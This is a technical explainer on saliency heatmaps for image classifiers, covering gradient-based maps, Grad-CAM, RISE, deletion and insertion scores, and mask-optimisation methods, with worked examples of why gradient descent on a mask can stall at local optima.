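# Saliency heatmaps found by optimising a mask: local optima and the use of integrated gradients

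## What a saliency heatmap shows and how it is tested

A saliency heatmap gives each pixel in an image a number for its relative importance to one prediction about that image (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023, *COSE*). It is usually shown as a colour overlay, with red for the most important pixels. Researchers use heatmaps to find out whether an image classifier relies on the object it names or on something else in the picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used network, detected a cow. The heatmap for "cow" lay over the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

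Many methods compute such a map directly from the network's derivatives. Others search for it by adjusting a mask over the image until hiding a small region sharply lowers the classifier's confidence. That search sometimes ends at a poor mask. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020) proposed I-GOS, which guides the search with integrated gradients, an average of gradients over many versions of the image, instead of the ordinary gradient. I-GOS also differs from the earlier mask search in other ways, so it is unclear whether its results are due to the integrated gradients.

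### Scores, probabilities and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class it knows. A typical network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes 224×224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all, and returns 1,000 class scores. Write f_c(I) for the score of class c on the image I. These raw scores, or logits, have no fixed range. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

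p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Take a network with three classes and raw scores of 6 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for car. The softmax gives dog a probability of about 0.88. If the cat score now falls from 4 to 0, the probability of dog rises above 0.99, although the dog score has not moved. And if all three scores rise by 10, no probability changes at all.

The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels is the list of derivatives ∂f_c/∂I_i, one for each of the 150,528 input values. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in a single backward pass.

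Researchers disagree about whether to differentiate the raw score or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the raw score when they generated images typical of a class because, as in the dog example, a procedure can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Most later methods built on a network's internal activations also use raw scores, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). However, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add the same term, driven by one corner of its last pooling layer, to every raw score. The term cancels in the softmax, so the classifier's behaviour and the heatmaps computed from probabilities stay the same, but the heatmaps computed from raw scores are badly distorted.

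Probabilities have the opposite problem, because their gradient nearly vanishes for the predictions people most want explained. The derivative of p_c with respect to its own raw score is p_c(1 − p_c), which is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Papers on masks also differ. Qi and colleagues describe f_c as usually the raw score, while the earlier mask method they build on minimises the softmax probability.

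### From the gradient to a heatmap

Change the image by a small amount Δ_i at each input value i. The first-order Taylor approximation treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of I:

f_c(I + Δ) ≈ f_c(I) + Σ_i (∂f_c/∂I_i) Δ_i

A small change to an input value with a large derivative changes the score a lot, so the size of the derivative is a natural first measure of importance. Simonyan and colleagues built the simplest heatmap from it by taking the absolute value of each derivative and displaying, at each pixel, the largest value across the three colour channels.

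A linear classifier, f_c(I) = w·I + b, motivates the use of gradients as heatmaps, because a pixel with a large weight has a large influence on the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the same example to object. The gradient of a linear classifier is w for every image, so a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a beach and an entirely black frame all get the same heatmap. That heatmap cannot show what the score of any particular image depends on. Deep networks are non-linear, so their gradient maps do differ between images. Fong and Vedaldi argued that non-linearity reduces the problem without removing it, and that this can explain why gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses even in parts of the image that contain little of interest.

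Their diagnosis is that the Taylor formula allows for any change Δ whatever, when the change of interest is removal. A mask makes removal precise. Let M hold a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the corresponding pixel of a baseline image Ĩ. The masked image is

Φ(I, M) = I⊙M + Ĩ⊙(1 − M)

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays position by position. With every mask value at 1 the image is intact. Now lower one mask value slightly from there. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

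∂f_c/∂M_i = (∂f_c/∂I_i) · (I_i − Ĩ_i)

For a colour image, the three channels are added together. If the baseline is all zeros, the right-hand side is the gradient multiplied by the input, which is the heatmap known as gradient times input. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

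A linear classifier with two pixels shows the advantage of gradient times input over the plain gradient. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, the pixel values are 0 and 5, and the bias b is 0, so the score is 5. The plain gradient ranks the first pixel higher, even though that pixel contributes nothing to the score. Gradient times input gives 0 and 5, which is how much the score falls when each pixel is set to zero separately.

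The gain depends on the baseline. Standard networks can't leave a pixel out without retraining, so a method has to replace it with something. The replacement comes from a baseline image, which contains almost no evidence for the class. Qi and colleagues ask for one whose score on class c is close to the lowest the network can produce, and in practice use a constant image, random noise or a heavily blurred copy of the original. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list the average of the training data and a randomly drawn training sample. Each of these is also a possible input, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a pixel may therefore have the baseline value either because it is missing or because the scene really looks like that. With a black baseline, gradient times input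 assigns zero to every black pixel, which could remove the evidence the user is looking for in the case of the black sheep mistaken for a cow.

The other limitation is that a derivative describes only infinitesimal changes, and no choice of baseline fixes this. Shrikumar and colleagues give a toy network that outputs 0.1 when its two inputs are both −1 and would output 0.5 if both were zero. The gradient at −1 is zero for both inputs, because the internal unit that connects them to the output is switched off there and a tiny change does not switch it on. Gradient and gradient times input therefore both assign zero importance to each input. Qi and colleagues object more generally to all methods that compute a map in one backward step, because in a highly non-linear network the effect of a tiny change need not resemble the effect of a change large enough to alter the decision.

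### Grad-CAM and RISE

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal layers rather than on pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and produces one grid of activations, a feature map, per filter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from an image, a class and the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer. They compute the gradient of the raw class score with respect to every cell of every feature map and average it over each map, which gives one weight α_k per map. The heatmap is the weighted sum Σ_k α_k A^k with all negative values set to zero, because negative cells probably belong to other classes. It has the same resolution as the feature maps, which is 14×14 for VGG19 and 7×7 for ResNet50, so each cell covers 16×16 or 32×32 pixels of a 224×224 image. Bilinear enlargement then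 makes it look smooth. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Vision transformers have no feature maps of this kind, but Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to them anyway, most without fully explaining how they adapted it.

RISE uses only the network's output probabilities, so it needs no gradients or access to the network's internals. Petsiuk and colleagues generate thousands of random 7×7 grids, with each cell set to 0 or 1 with equal chance. They enlarge each grid smoothly to 256×256, crop a 224×224 window at a random offset, multiply the image I by the resulting mask M_j and record the probability p_c of class c. The importance of pixel i is the average of its mask values, weighted by those probabilities: S_i = Σ_j p_c(I⊙M_j) · M_j,i / (N · E[M]), where N is the number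 of masks and E[M] is the average mask value. A pixel scores high if the class probability tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The map has the full 224×224 resolution, but because it is built from soft blocks about 32 pixels wide, it is smooth and sometimes noisy, and thin structures tend to get lost. RISE is also slow. Qi and colleagues measured about 62 seconds per image on ResNet50, compared with less than one second for Grad-CAM.

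### The deletion and insertion scores

Different methods can give different heatmaps for the same prediction, so a test is needed to compare them. Petsiuk and colleagues argue against judging a heatmap by how well it matches an outline that a human draws around the object. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct heatmap marks the road, but comparing it with the outline of the car counts that as an error. Petsiuk and colleagues instead proposed two scores that involve only the classifier, one of which is the deletion score.

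1. Rank all pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Record the probability p_c of the class on the untouched image.
3. Replace the N highest-ranked pixels with baseline values and record p_c again.
4. Repeat with the next N pixels until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot p_c against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

If the map highlights the pixels the classifier relies on, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the area under the probability curve as the original pixels are restored to the baseline image in the same order, so a higher score is better. Both scores use the softmax probability, so they lie between 0 and 1.

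Suppose the probability of the class is 0.9 on the full image and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 after the removal of 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the four strips, each 0.25 wide:

0.25 × [(0.9 + 0.3)/2 + (0.3 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0.05)/2 + (0.05 + 0)/2] = 0.225

A worse heatmap for the same image might put background first in the order of removal, giving probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The area under this curve is 0.6. Both curves begin and end at the same values, so the difference in area comes entirely from the order of removal. Real evaluations take many more steps. *Poly-CAM* (2022), for example, uses 224 steps of 224 pixels, which covers a 224×224 image exactly. When a map is coarser than the image, Qi and colleagues remove whole cells of the map, so the step size depends on the map's resolution.

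The deletion and insertion scores test different images. A quarter of the way along the deletion curve, the classifier receives the image without the quarter of its pixels that the map ranks highest, while at the same point on the insertion curve it receives only those pixels. Deletion therefore measures whether the marked region is necessary for the decision, and insertion measures whether it is sufficient. A map can do well on one and badly on the other. In Qi and colleagues' tests on ResNet50, the map from integrated gradients alone had a better deletion score than RISE (0.0907 against 0.1196) but a far worse insertion score (0.2921 against 0.5637). They recommend reading the two scores together, partly because a mask that merely tricks the network can also achieve a low deletion score.

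These scores also need a baseline, and Petsiuk and colleagues used a different one for each. For deletion, they set removed pixels to zero because blurring a small patch barely affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and what remains visible in the patch. For insertion, they started with a blurred copy because restoring pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp-edged shapes that can themselves affect the classification. For example, an oval patch on grey may be classified as a balloon. Qi and colleagues found that this blur did not always reduce the network's confidence to zero, so they used a single, more heavily blurred image for both scores.

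The choice of baseline changes the scores considerably. On ResNet50, RISE has an insertion score of 0.7267 in Petsiuk and colleagues' own evaluation and 0.5637 in Qi and colleagues'. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the blur, though their sample of 5,000 images may also have contributed. Later papers still use different baselines. *Poly-CAM* blurs with a kernel 11 pixels wide, *FRInGe* (2026) averages over a 23-pixel window for a 224-pixel image, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a blank image. The baseline can even change how methods rank, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found when it compared the deletion scores of more than 15 methods under different baselines. Comparisons within one study that uses the same baseline for all methods are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across studies.

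### One-step methods do not search

Gradient saliency, gradient times input and Grad-CAM are fixed calculations that take one backward pass or part of one. RISE takes longer, but it only averages over randomly drawn masks and never revises a mask in light of the result. None of these methods runs an optimisation, so none can get stuck in a local optimum. A poor gradient map reflects the limits of what a derivative at a single image can reveal, and more computing time would not improve it.

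Searching for a mask by gradient descent can end at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a better mask exists elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi's objective is low when hiding a small region removes most of the class score. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of that objective at the current mask and changes the mask a little in the direction that lowers the objective, for 300 iterations in their experiments. If the search starts with every mask value at 1, the classifier's part of the first gradient is the product (∂f_c/∂I_i)(I_i − Ĩ_i) from above. Gradient times input therefore amounts to only the first step of a mask search with a zero baseline.

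Qi and colleagues show two cases that they interpret as the mask search getting stuck in a local optimum. In a photograph that the network labels as a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, the mask selected a person, and in a photograph of an impala it selected the grass. The pictures alone do not prove this interpretation. The network could be using grass to help recognise an impala, in which case the mask would be correct even though a viewer expects it to select the animal. Showing that the search got stuck would require another mask for the same image with a lower value of the same objective.

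## Finding a heatmap by optimising a mask

The mask that Fong and Vedaldi's search finds depends on what replaces the hidden pixels and on several penalties that rule out unwanted masks.

### Three ways to hide a pixel

Fong and Vedaldi want a hidden region to resemble a plausible imaging effect, because they are interested in how the network behaves under normal conditions. They have no model of how photographs come about, so they use three simple substitutes. At pixel u, the masked image Φ(I, M) has the value

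- constant colour: M(u)·I(u) + (1 − M(u))·μ0
- noise: M(u)·I(u) + (1 − M(u))·η(u)
- blur: Σ_v g_σ(v − u)·I(v), with σ = σ0·(1 − M(u))

Here μ0 is an average colour, η(u) is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel, and g_σ is a set of Gaussian weights that add up to 1 and have a standard deviation of σ pixels. The maximum value of σ is σ0 = 10 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi's paper gives the width of the blur as σ0·M(u), which would blur the pixels that the mask should keep. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has 1 − M(u) in place of M(u).

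The constant colour and the noise fit the formula I⊙M + Ĩ⊙(1 − M), with a plain or a noisy baseline image Ĩ. For blur, the mask value instead sets the strength of the blur at each pixel. A value of 0.5 blurs the pixel with a standard deviation of 5, whereas blending the photograph with one heavily blurred copy at 0.5 would leave the fine detail at about half its contrast. The two methods give the same result wherever the mask is 0 or 1, and I-GOS uses the blend, which is simpler.

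Fong and Vedaldi use blur by default, since a patch of plain colour or noise has sharp edges that the network may react to. However, blur may remove less information than plain colour does. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this by the entropy of the network's prediction, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 6.91 when 1,000 classes share it equally. On ResNet50, a plain grey image gave an entropy of 5.09, while photographs blurred with a standard deviation of 10 gave 3.22 on average, so the network still clearly favoured some classes when the photographs were blurred. On GoogLeNet, the network in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, the values were 4.08 and 4.09, so using blur instead of grey probably did little harm to their results.

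### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi describe two versions of the search:

- deletion game: minimise λ‖1 − M‖₁ + f_c(Φ(I, M))
- preservation game: minimise λ‖M‖₁ − f_c(Φ(I, M))

The term ‖1 − M‖₁ is the sum of 1 − M(u) over the whole mask, so it measures how much of the image the mask hides, while ‖M‖₁ measures how much stays visible. The aim of the deletion game is to hide as little as possible while making the class score collapse, and that of the preservation game is to keep as little as possible visible while the score stays high. The weight λ sets how much the size of the hidden or visible region counts relative to the class score. The heatmap is 1 − M after the deletion game but M after the preservation game, because in the preservation game the important pixels are the ones the mask keeps.

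The two games can produce different masks for the same image. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and either one is enough for the network to predict "dog". The deletion game has to hide both dogs, while the preservation game can keep just one. If the network recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible, deletion can hide one wheel, but preservation has to keep both. Wagner and colleagues found that deletion usually marks fewer pixels. They suggest that a small edit can be enough to change the predicted breed of a dog, whereas preserving a prediction requires a good deal of evidence.

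Ideally, the size penalty would count hidden pixels, and every mask value would be 0 or 1. Finding the best such mask is NP-hard, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, and even a 28×28 mask has 2^784 possible settings. If the values can instead vary between 0 and 1, and the penalty is their sum, the objective has a derivative for every mask value. Gradient descent can then optimise it, but only by searching locally.

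### The full objective

Score and size alone are not enough. Fong and Vedaldi found that the simple deletion game readily produces adversarial masks, which lower the score through a quirk of the network instead of hiding the evidence. They therefore extended the objective to

minimise λ1‖1 − M‖₁ + λ2 Σ_u ‖∇M(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(I(· − τ), M↑))]

where M is now a small mask, M↑ is the same mask enlarged to the size of the image, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ of the image relative to the mask.

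The class score f_c, for which Fong and Vedaldi use the softmax probability, makes the mask depend on the image and the class. Without it, the best mask would hide nothing. The size penalty stops the mask from getting a low score simply by hiding the entire image. With the published weight of λ1 = 10⁻⁴, and ignoring the smoothness term, hiding one more cell of the mask reduces the objective if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001.

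The second term, total variation, discourages scattered specks and ragged outlines. It sums the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β. With the published values, λ2 = 10⁻² and β = 3, a single hidden cell surrounded by visible ones differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours and adds a penalty of 0.04, which is 400 times its size penalty. Hiding an isolated cell therefore improves the objective only if it lowers the probability by more than 4 percentage points.

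The power of 3 also favours soft edges. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1 to the sum, while the same drop in four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625. If β were 1, both would add 1.

Jitter discourages masks that work only in one exact position. Fong and Vedaldi reason that a good explanation should still hold if the mask moves slightly. A mask that hides a dog's face still works after such a shift, but a pattern tuned to individual pixels usually doesn't. Using a low-resolution mask also helps, because it is too coarse to contain fine patterns.

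To test whether these measures work, Fong and Vedaldi blurred their finished masks further, thresholded them at various levels to make them binary, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The class probability fell quickly whether the simplified masks blurred the region, filled it with a constant colour or replaced it with noise, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks usually cover regions the network relies on, because a pattern tuned to one kind of deletion would be unlikely to still work after both the simplification and the change of filling. It is weaker evidence about any single image. The method also failed to produce clear heatmaps for very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and smoothness penalties.

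### One run with the published settings

Fong and Vedaldi's standard run explains a prediction by GoogLeNet and goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting mask. Blur a disc in the centre of the image and enlarge the disc until it suppresses the score by 99%, on a scale where the original image counts as 0% and the fully blurred image as 100%. If the probability is 0.9 on the original and 0 on the blurred image, the disc has to bring it down to 0.009.
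2. Soften the edge of the disc and shrink the mask to 28×28, which gives 784 adjustable values.
3. Enlarge the mask eightfold to 224×224 and smooth it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 5 pixels.
4. Shift the mask by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3 and blur the image wherever the mask is low.
5. Run the network on the masked image and add the penalties to the class probability.
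6. Back-propagate to get the derivative of this total with respect to each of the 784 values, and update them.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 300 iterations and display 1 − M.

The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each value's step by running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. With a learning rate of 0.1, a mask value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly 0.1 per iteration, so it can go from 0 to 1 in about ten iterations. Each iteration requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the run takes about 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

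At the start, the disc already hides the evidence for the class. The size penalty pushes the mask values back towards 1, and the class score opposes this wherever uncovering a cell would reveal the evidence. If the optimisation works, the disc shrinks around the evidence until uncovering any more cells would raise the objective.

The choice of starting mask affects the result. In their *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi report that they also tried random starting values and masks set entirely to 0, 0.5 or 1. A mask that roughly covers the object worked best. This suggests that the search does not always find the best mask, since otherwise the starting point would affect only how long it took. They tried disc radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5, and softened the edge of the disc so that it would not trigger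 an artefact.

An advantage of this method is that anyone can check the heatmap by editing the image. For one photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, but blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask selected a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi hid each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They then looked through some ImageNet images for that class, which appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

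### Fixing the area: extremal perturbations

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) criticised this objective because class score, mask size and smoothness have no common unit, so it is unclear what the trade-off between them means. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

Suppose that hiding 100 of the 784 cells lowers the class probability to 0.05, and hiding 300 cells lowers it to 0.01. With λ1 = 10⁻⁴ and no smoothness term, the objective is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 for the small mask and 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 for the large one, so the large mask is better. With λ1 = 10⁻³, the totals are 0.15 and 0.31, so the small mask is better. In the 2017 paper, λ1 is 10⁻⁴ by default and 10⁻³ in tests of how well the masks locate objects.

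The remedy is to fix the area in advance. Among all sufficiently smooth masks that keep a given fraction a of the image's n pixels, Fong and colleagues look for the one with the highest score:

M_a = argmax f_c(Φ(I, M)), subject to ‖M‖₁ = a·n

This is the preservation game without the trade-off. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* also includes a deletion variant and a dual variant. The dual variant maximises the score inside the mask minus the score outside it.

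Gradient descent cannot enforce an exact area directly, so Fong and colleagues use a penalty on the sorted mask values. They arrange all the values of M from smallest to largest and compare them with a target list r_a, which consists of (1 − a)·n zeros followed by a·n ones:

R_a(M) = ‖sort(M) − r_a‖²

For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with two values of 1 and eight of 0 has a penalty of 0, wherever the two ones are. A mask with all ten values at 0.2 has the same sum, but its penalty is 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6. The sorted penalty therefore enforces the area and, unlike a limit on the sum alone, also pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

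The search maximises f_c − λR_a, which again includes a weight, but λ now serves to bring the mask's area almost exactly to its target. Fong and colleagues therefore make λ as large as numerical stability allows, starting at 300 and doubling it after one third and two thirds of the run. They argue that its precise value then hardly affects which mask the search finds.

Smoothness no longer needs a penalty, because the construction of the mask guarantees it. The search adjusts a small auxiliary mask M̄ and computes the real mask from it by

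M(u) = max_v k(u − v)·M̄(v)

where the kernel k equals 1 at its centre and falls off gradually. Ordinary smoothing would average neighbouring values, which flattens peaks. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, for instance, a single 1 among zeros shrinks to 0.5. Taking the maximum with a kernel of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 keeps the 1 and puts 0.5 on each side. Fong and colleagues prove that the resulting mask never changes more steeply than the kernel allows. A true maximum passes a gradient to only one auxiliary value per pixel, so they replace it with a smooth approximation that spreads the gradient over several values.

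They then repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that keeps the class score at or above a chosen threshold, usually the score of the unmasked image. In one photograph of a porcupine, showing only about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than showing all of it. Hiding about 20% of the image lowered the score about as much as blurring all of it.

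Each area gets its own run of 1,600 iterations of gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Every run starts with all mask values at 1. Six areas take 9,600 iterations, compared with 300 for the original method. Fong and colleagues say their changes remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimisation problem, which seems too strong because someone still has to choose the kernel, the amount of blur, the schedule for λ and the score threshold. However, these choices no longer trade the class score against the size of the mask.

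Fong and colleagues present the extremal mask as especially informative because, by definition, no smaller mask keeps the score as high. This holds only if each M_a is the best mask of its area. Fixing the area makes "the best mask" well defined, but in practice M_a is whatever mask the gradient search has reached after 1,600 iterations, so a smaller mask that keeps the score as high may exist.

One of their results bears on this indirectly. If larger masks show the network more evidence, the score should rise with the mask's area. Below the extremal area, it did so for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. Fong and colleagues conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The result also suggests that the separate searches rarely fail badly at one area after succeeding at a smaller one. But the test is easy to pass. Only one of the six areas above is smaller than 10%, so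 an image whose extremal mask covers 10% has no pair of scores to compare and passes automatically. An image could also pass if the searches settled on the same second-best region at every area.

Independent runs can also produce masks that cover different parts of an image. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, point out that extremal perturbations start from scratch for each area, so a 10% mask need not contain the 5% mask and may select a different region. They instead train a small network that takes a position and an area and returns the mask value, which makes the masks change more gradually as the area grows. Even so, different random starting weights sometimes led to plausible masks of the same image that did not overlap at all. Byra and Skibbe take this to mean that an image can have more than one valid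 explanation. It could also mean that some of the runs stopped at a worse mask, and telling which is true would require comparing the objective values.

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, restrict the mask much further. They argue that masks with a separate value for every cell still tend to fragment without strong regularisation, and instead describe the region by a single closed curve around a movable centre. The curve has 2K + 3 adjustable numbers, where K is the number of waves that make up its outline. Gradients from the classifier still guide the search. In one example, curves started from nine different positions all ended up on the same object. However, Karimzadeh and colleagues note that a curve is less prone to local optima if it starts closer to the evidence, particularly when the object has an irregular shape. The curve also favours round, compact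 regions and captures elongated objects poorly.

### One mask value per pixel and colour

Wagner and colleagues give every pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel, with neither a smoothness penalty nor a coarse mask. To keep the optimisation from adding evidence that is not in the image, they filter the gradients inside the network during back-propagation. They set hidden values to zero, which corresponds to grey, and run 500 iterations of gradient descent from a mask close to 1 everywhere. For the size penalty, they try up to 13 weights between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰ on each image and, in the deletion game, stop when the predicted class changes. They therefore choose the weight by a stated criterion, but it differs from image to image.

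The masks follow edges and thin structures, such as the wires of a fence, and can also show whether colour matters. On VGG16, the preservation masks for school buses kept mostly yellow, while those for minivans kept edges and often lost the colour of the car. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of images that the network had classified correctly. After the swap, the network still classified 8.3% of the school buses correctly, compared with 83.3% of the minivans.

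## Why gradient descent on the mask stops at poor solutions

Gradient descent moves downhill, so whether it finds the best mask depends on the shape of the objective. If the objective is convex, gradient descent can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one, because a convex function has none. A function is convex if its value at any point on the straight line between two masks is no higher than the linear interpolation of its values at the two ends. The size penalty and total variation are convex, but the class score is not, because it comes from a highly non-linear network. Qi and colleagues blame the resulting "strong nonconvexity" for the poor masks that the 2017 search sometimes returns.

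### An example with two copies of the object

Consider an image with three regions: two copies of the object, with mask values a and b, and a background, with mask value c. Either copy is enough for the classifier, so let the score be a + b − ab. This is 1 if at least one copy is fully visible and 0 if both are hidden. Each fully hidden region costs λ = 0.1, and there is no smoothness penalty. The deletion game then minimises

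F(a, b, c) = a + b − ab + 0.1·[(1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c)]

With everything visible, F is 1.0. Hiding one copy raises it to 1.1, because the penalty goes up while the score stays at 1. Hiding both copies lowers it to 0.2, the lowest possible value.

If the search starts at the unmasked image, (1, 1, 1), the derivatives of the score with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both 0. Hiding a little of one copy has no effect while the other is in full view, and the background never affects the score. Only the size penalty has a nonzero slope, −0.1 for each mask value, so gradient descent would increase all three. The search never moves because they are already at their upper limit of 1.

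The starting point is a true local minimum. To see this, write x, y and z for the hidden amounts 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − c. The score becomes 1 − xy, and the change in the objective is

F − 1 = 0.1·(x + y + z) − xy

The product xy is at most (x + y)²/4, which is less than 0.1·(x + y) whenever x + y is between 0 and 0.4. If x and y are both 0, hiding some background adds to the penalty. Every small change to the mask therefore makes the objective worse.

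Suppose both copies fade together, so that x = y = t. The objective is then 1 + 0.2t − t². It rises to 1.01 at t = 0.1, returns to 1.0 at t = 0.2 and then falls to 0.2 at t = 1. A ridge 0.01 high therefore separates the starting mask from one whose objective is 0.8 lower. The ridge's height is λ², so a smaller λ lowers it but doesn't remove it.

The same path shows that the objective is not convex. Halfway along it, with both copies half hidden, F is 0.85. If F were convex, it would be at most 0.6 there, the average of its endpoint values of 1.0 and 0.2.

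### Saturation, redundancy and misleading valleys

The search in this example fails because the evidence is redundant. It can also fail with a single object if the score is saturated, meaning so close to its maximum that small changes barely affect it. Suppose there are only two classes, and the raw score of the object's class falls steadily from 10 to −10 as its mask value m goes from 1 to 0, while the other class stays at 0. At m = 1, the softmax probability is 0.99995 and its derivative with respect to m is about 0.0009. The size penalty's derivative is −0.1, over a hundred times larger in magnitude, so gradient descent leaves the object visible, although hiding it would reduce the objective from 1.0 to 0.1.

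Switching from the probability to the raw score removes the softmax saturation in this case, because the raw score has a constant slope of 20. It doesn't fix the tiny gradients caused by redundant evidence. If the raw score is some function g of a + b − ab, its derivative with respect to a is g′·(1 − b), which is zero at the unmasked image, where b = 1, whatever g is.

Redundant evidence seems to be common in real photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes a picture of a school bus for which the classifier was confident when given only the marked region and also when given only the rest of the image. Li's group then divided 5,000 ImageNet images into 7×7 grids and looked for minimal sets of cells that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such set, if two sets were allowed to share one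 cell. This figure does not estimate how often gradient descent gets stuck, because the derivatives in a real network are rarely exactly zero and one region may matter more than the other.

Redundancy does less harm in the preservation game, where two runs can keep different copies without either having failed.

In a third kind of failure, gradient descent follows a valley, a path along which the objective keeps falling, to the wrong region. Suppose the background also helps the classifier a little, and the score is (a + b − ab)·(0.8 + 0.2c). At the unmasked image, the derivatives for the two copies are still zero, but the derivative for the background is 0.2, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1. Gradient descent therefore hides the background, which lowers the objective from 1.0 to 0.9, and then stops with both copies still visible. Hiding only the two copies would have lowered it to 0.2.

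The resulting heatmap marks only the background, which does matter, but misses the much stronger evidence. The user would have no warning of this during the run, because the objective falls steadily and then levels off, as it does in a successful run.

### The yawl and the impala

A valley of this kind could explain why the 2017 method marked a person instead of the yawl and grass instead of the impala. Qi and colleagues also plotted deletion and insertion curves for both photographs. Compared with the 2017 method, the class probability dropped earlier when they removed the pixels that I-GOS ranked highest, and rose earlier when they inserted them. This means the network itself depends more on other pixels than on those the 2017 method marked, so the objection to that method's masks doesn't rest only on a viewer expecting to see a boat or an animal.

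Adversarial masks are another possible explanation. Qi and colleagues made these heatmaps at 224×224, where the mask has 50,176 adjustable values and adversarial masks are easier to find. An adversarial mask can have a very low objective, in which case the search has succeeded and the problem is the objective. Qi and colleagues report that the 2017 method's average insertion score on VGG19 was 0.4158 at 224×224 and 0.5335 at 28×28, which fits this explanation to some extent. But they also point out that insertion scores tend to be higher at low resolution for any method, because each step reveals a larger piece of the image.

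A weak baseline can also produce poor masks. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, completely blurred 2,000 correctly classified images, using the same 10-pixel standard deviation as Fong and Vedaldi. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. If an image stays recognisable when fully blurred, even the best mask can't lower the score much, so a better search would make little difference. This is less likely to explain the yawl and impala results, because Qi and colleagues used a heavier blur.

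The inventors of a competing method chose these two pictures, which show what a failed search might look like but not how often searches fail.

### What the starting mask, momentum and jitter can do

The simplest remedy for the stall in the three-region example is to start from a different point. With small steps, gradient descent ends with both copies hidden if a + b starts below 1.8, and returns to the unmasked image if it starts above 1.8. If a and b are drawn at random between 0 and 1, their sum is above 1.8 in only 2% of starts.

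Fong and Vedaldi's disc is a more deliberate choice, because it hides the evidence from the start. At a = b = 0, the score has a slope of 1 for each copy, so uncovering a copy raises the score ten times as much as it lowers the penalty. The search therefore keeps both copies hidden and uncovers the background. This is probably why a mask that roughly covered the object worked better in their trials than one that hid nothing.

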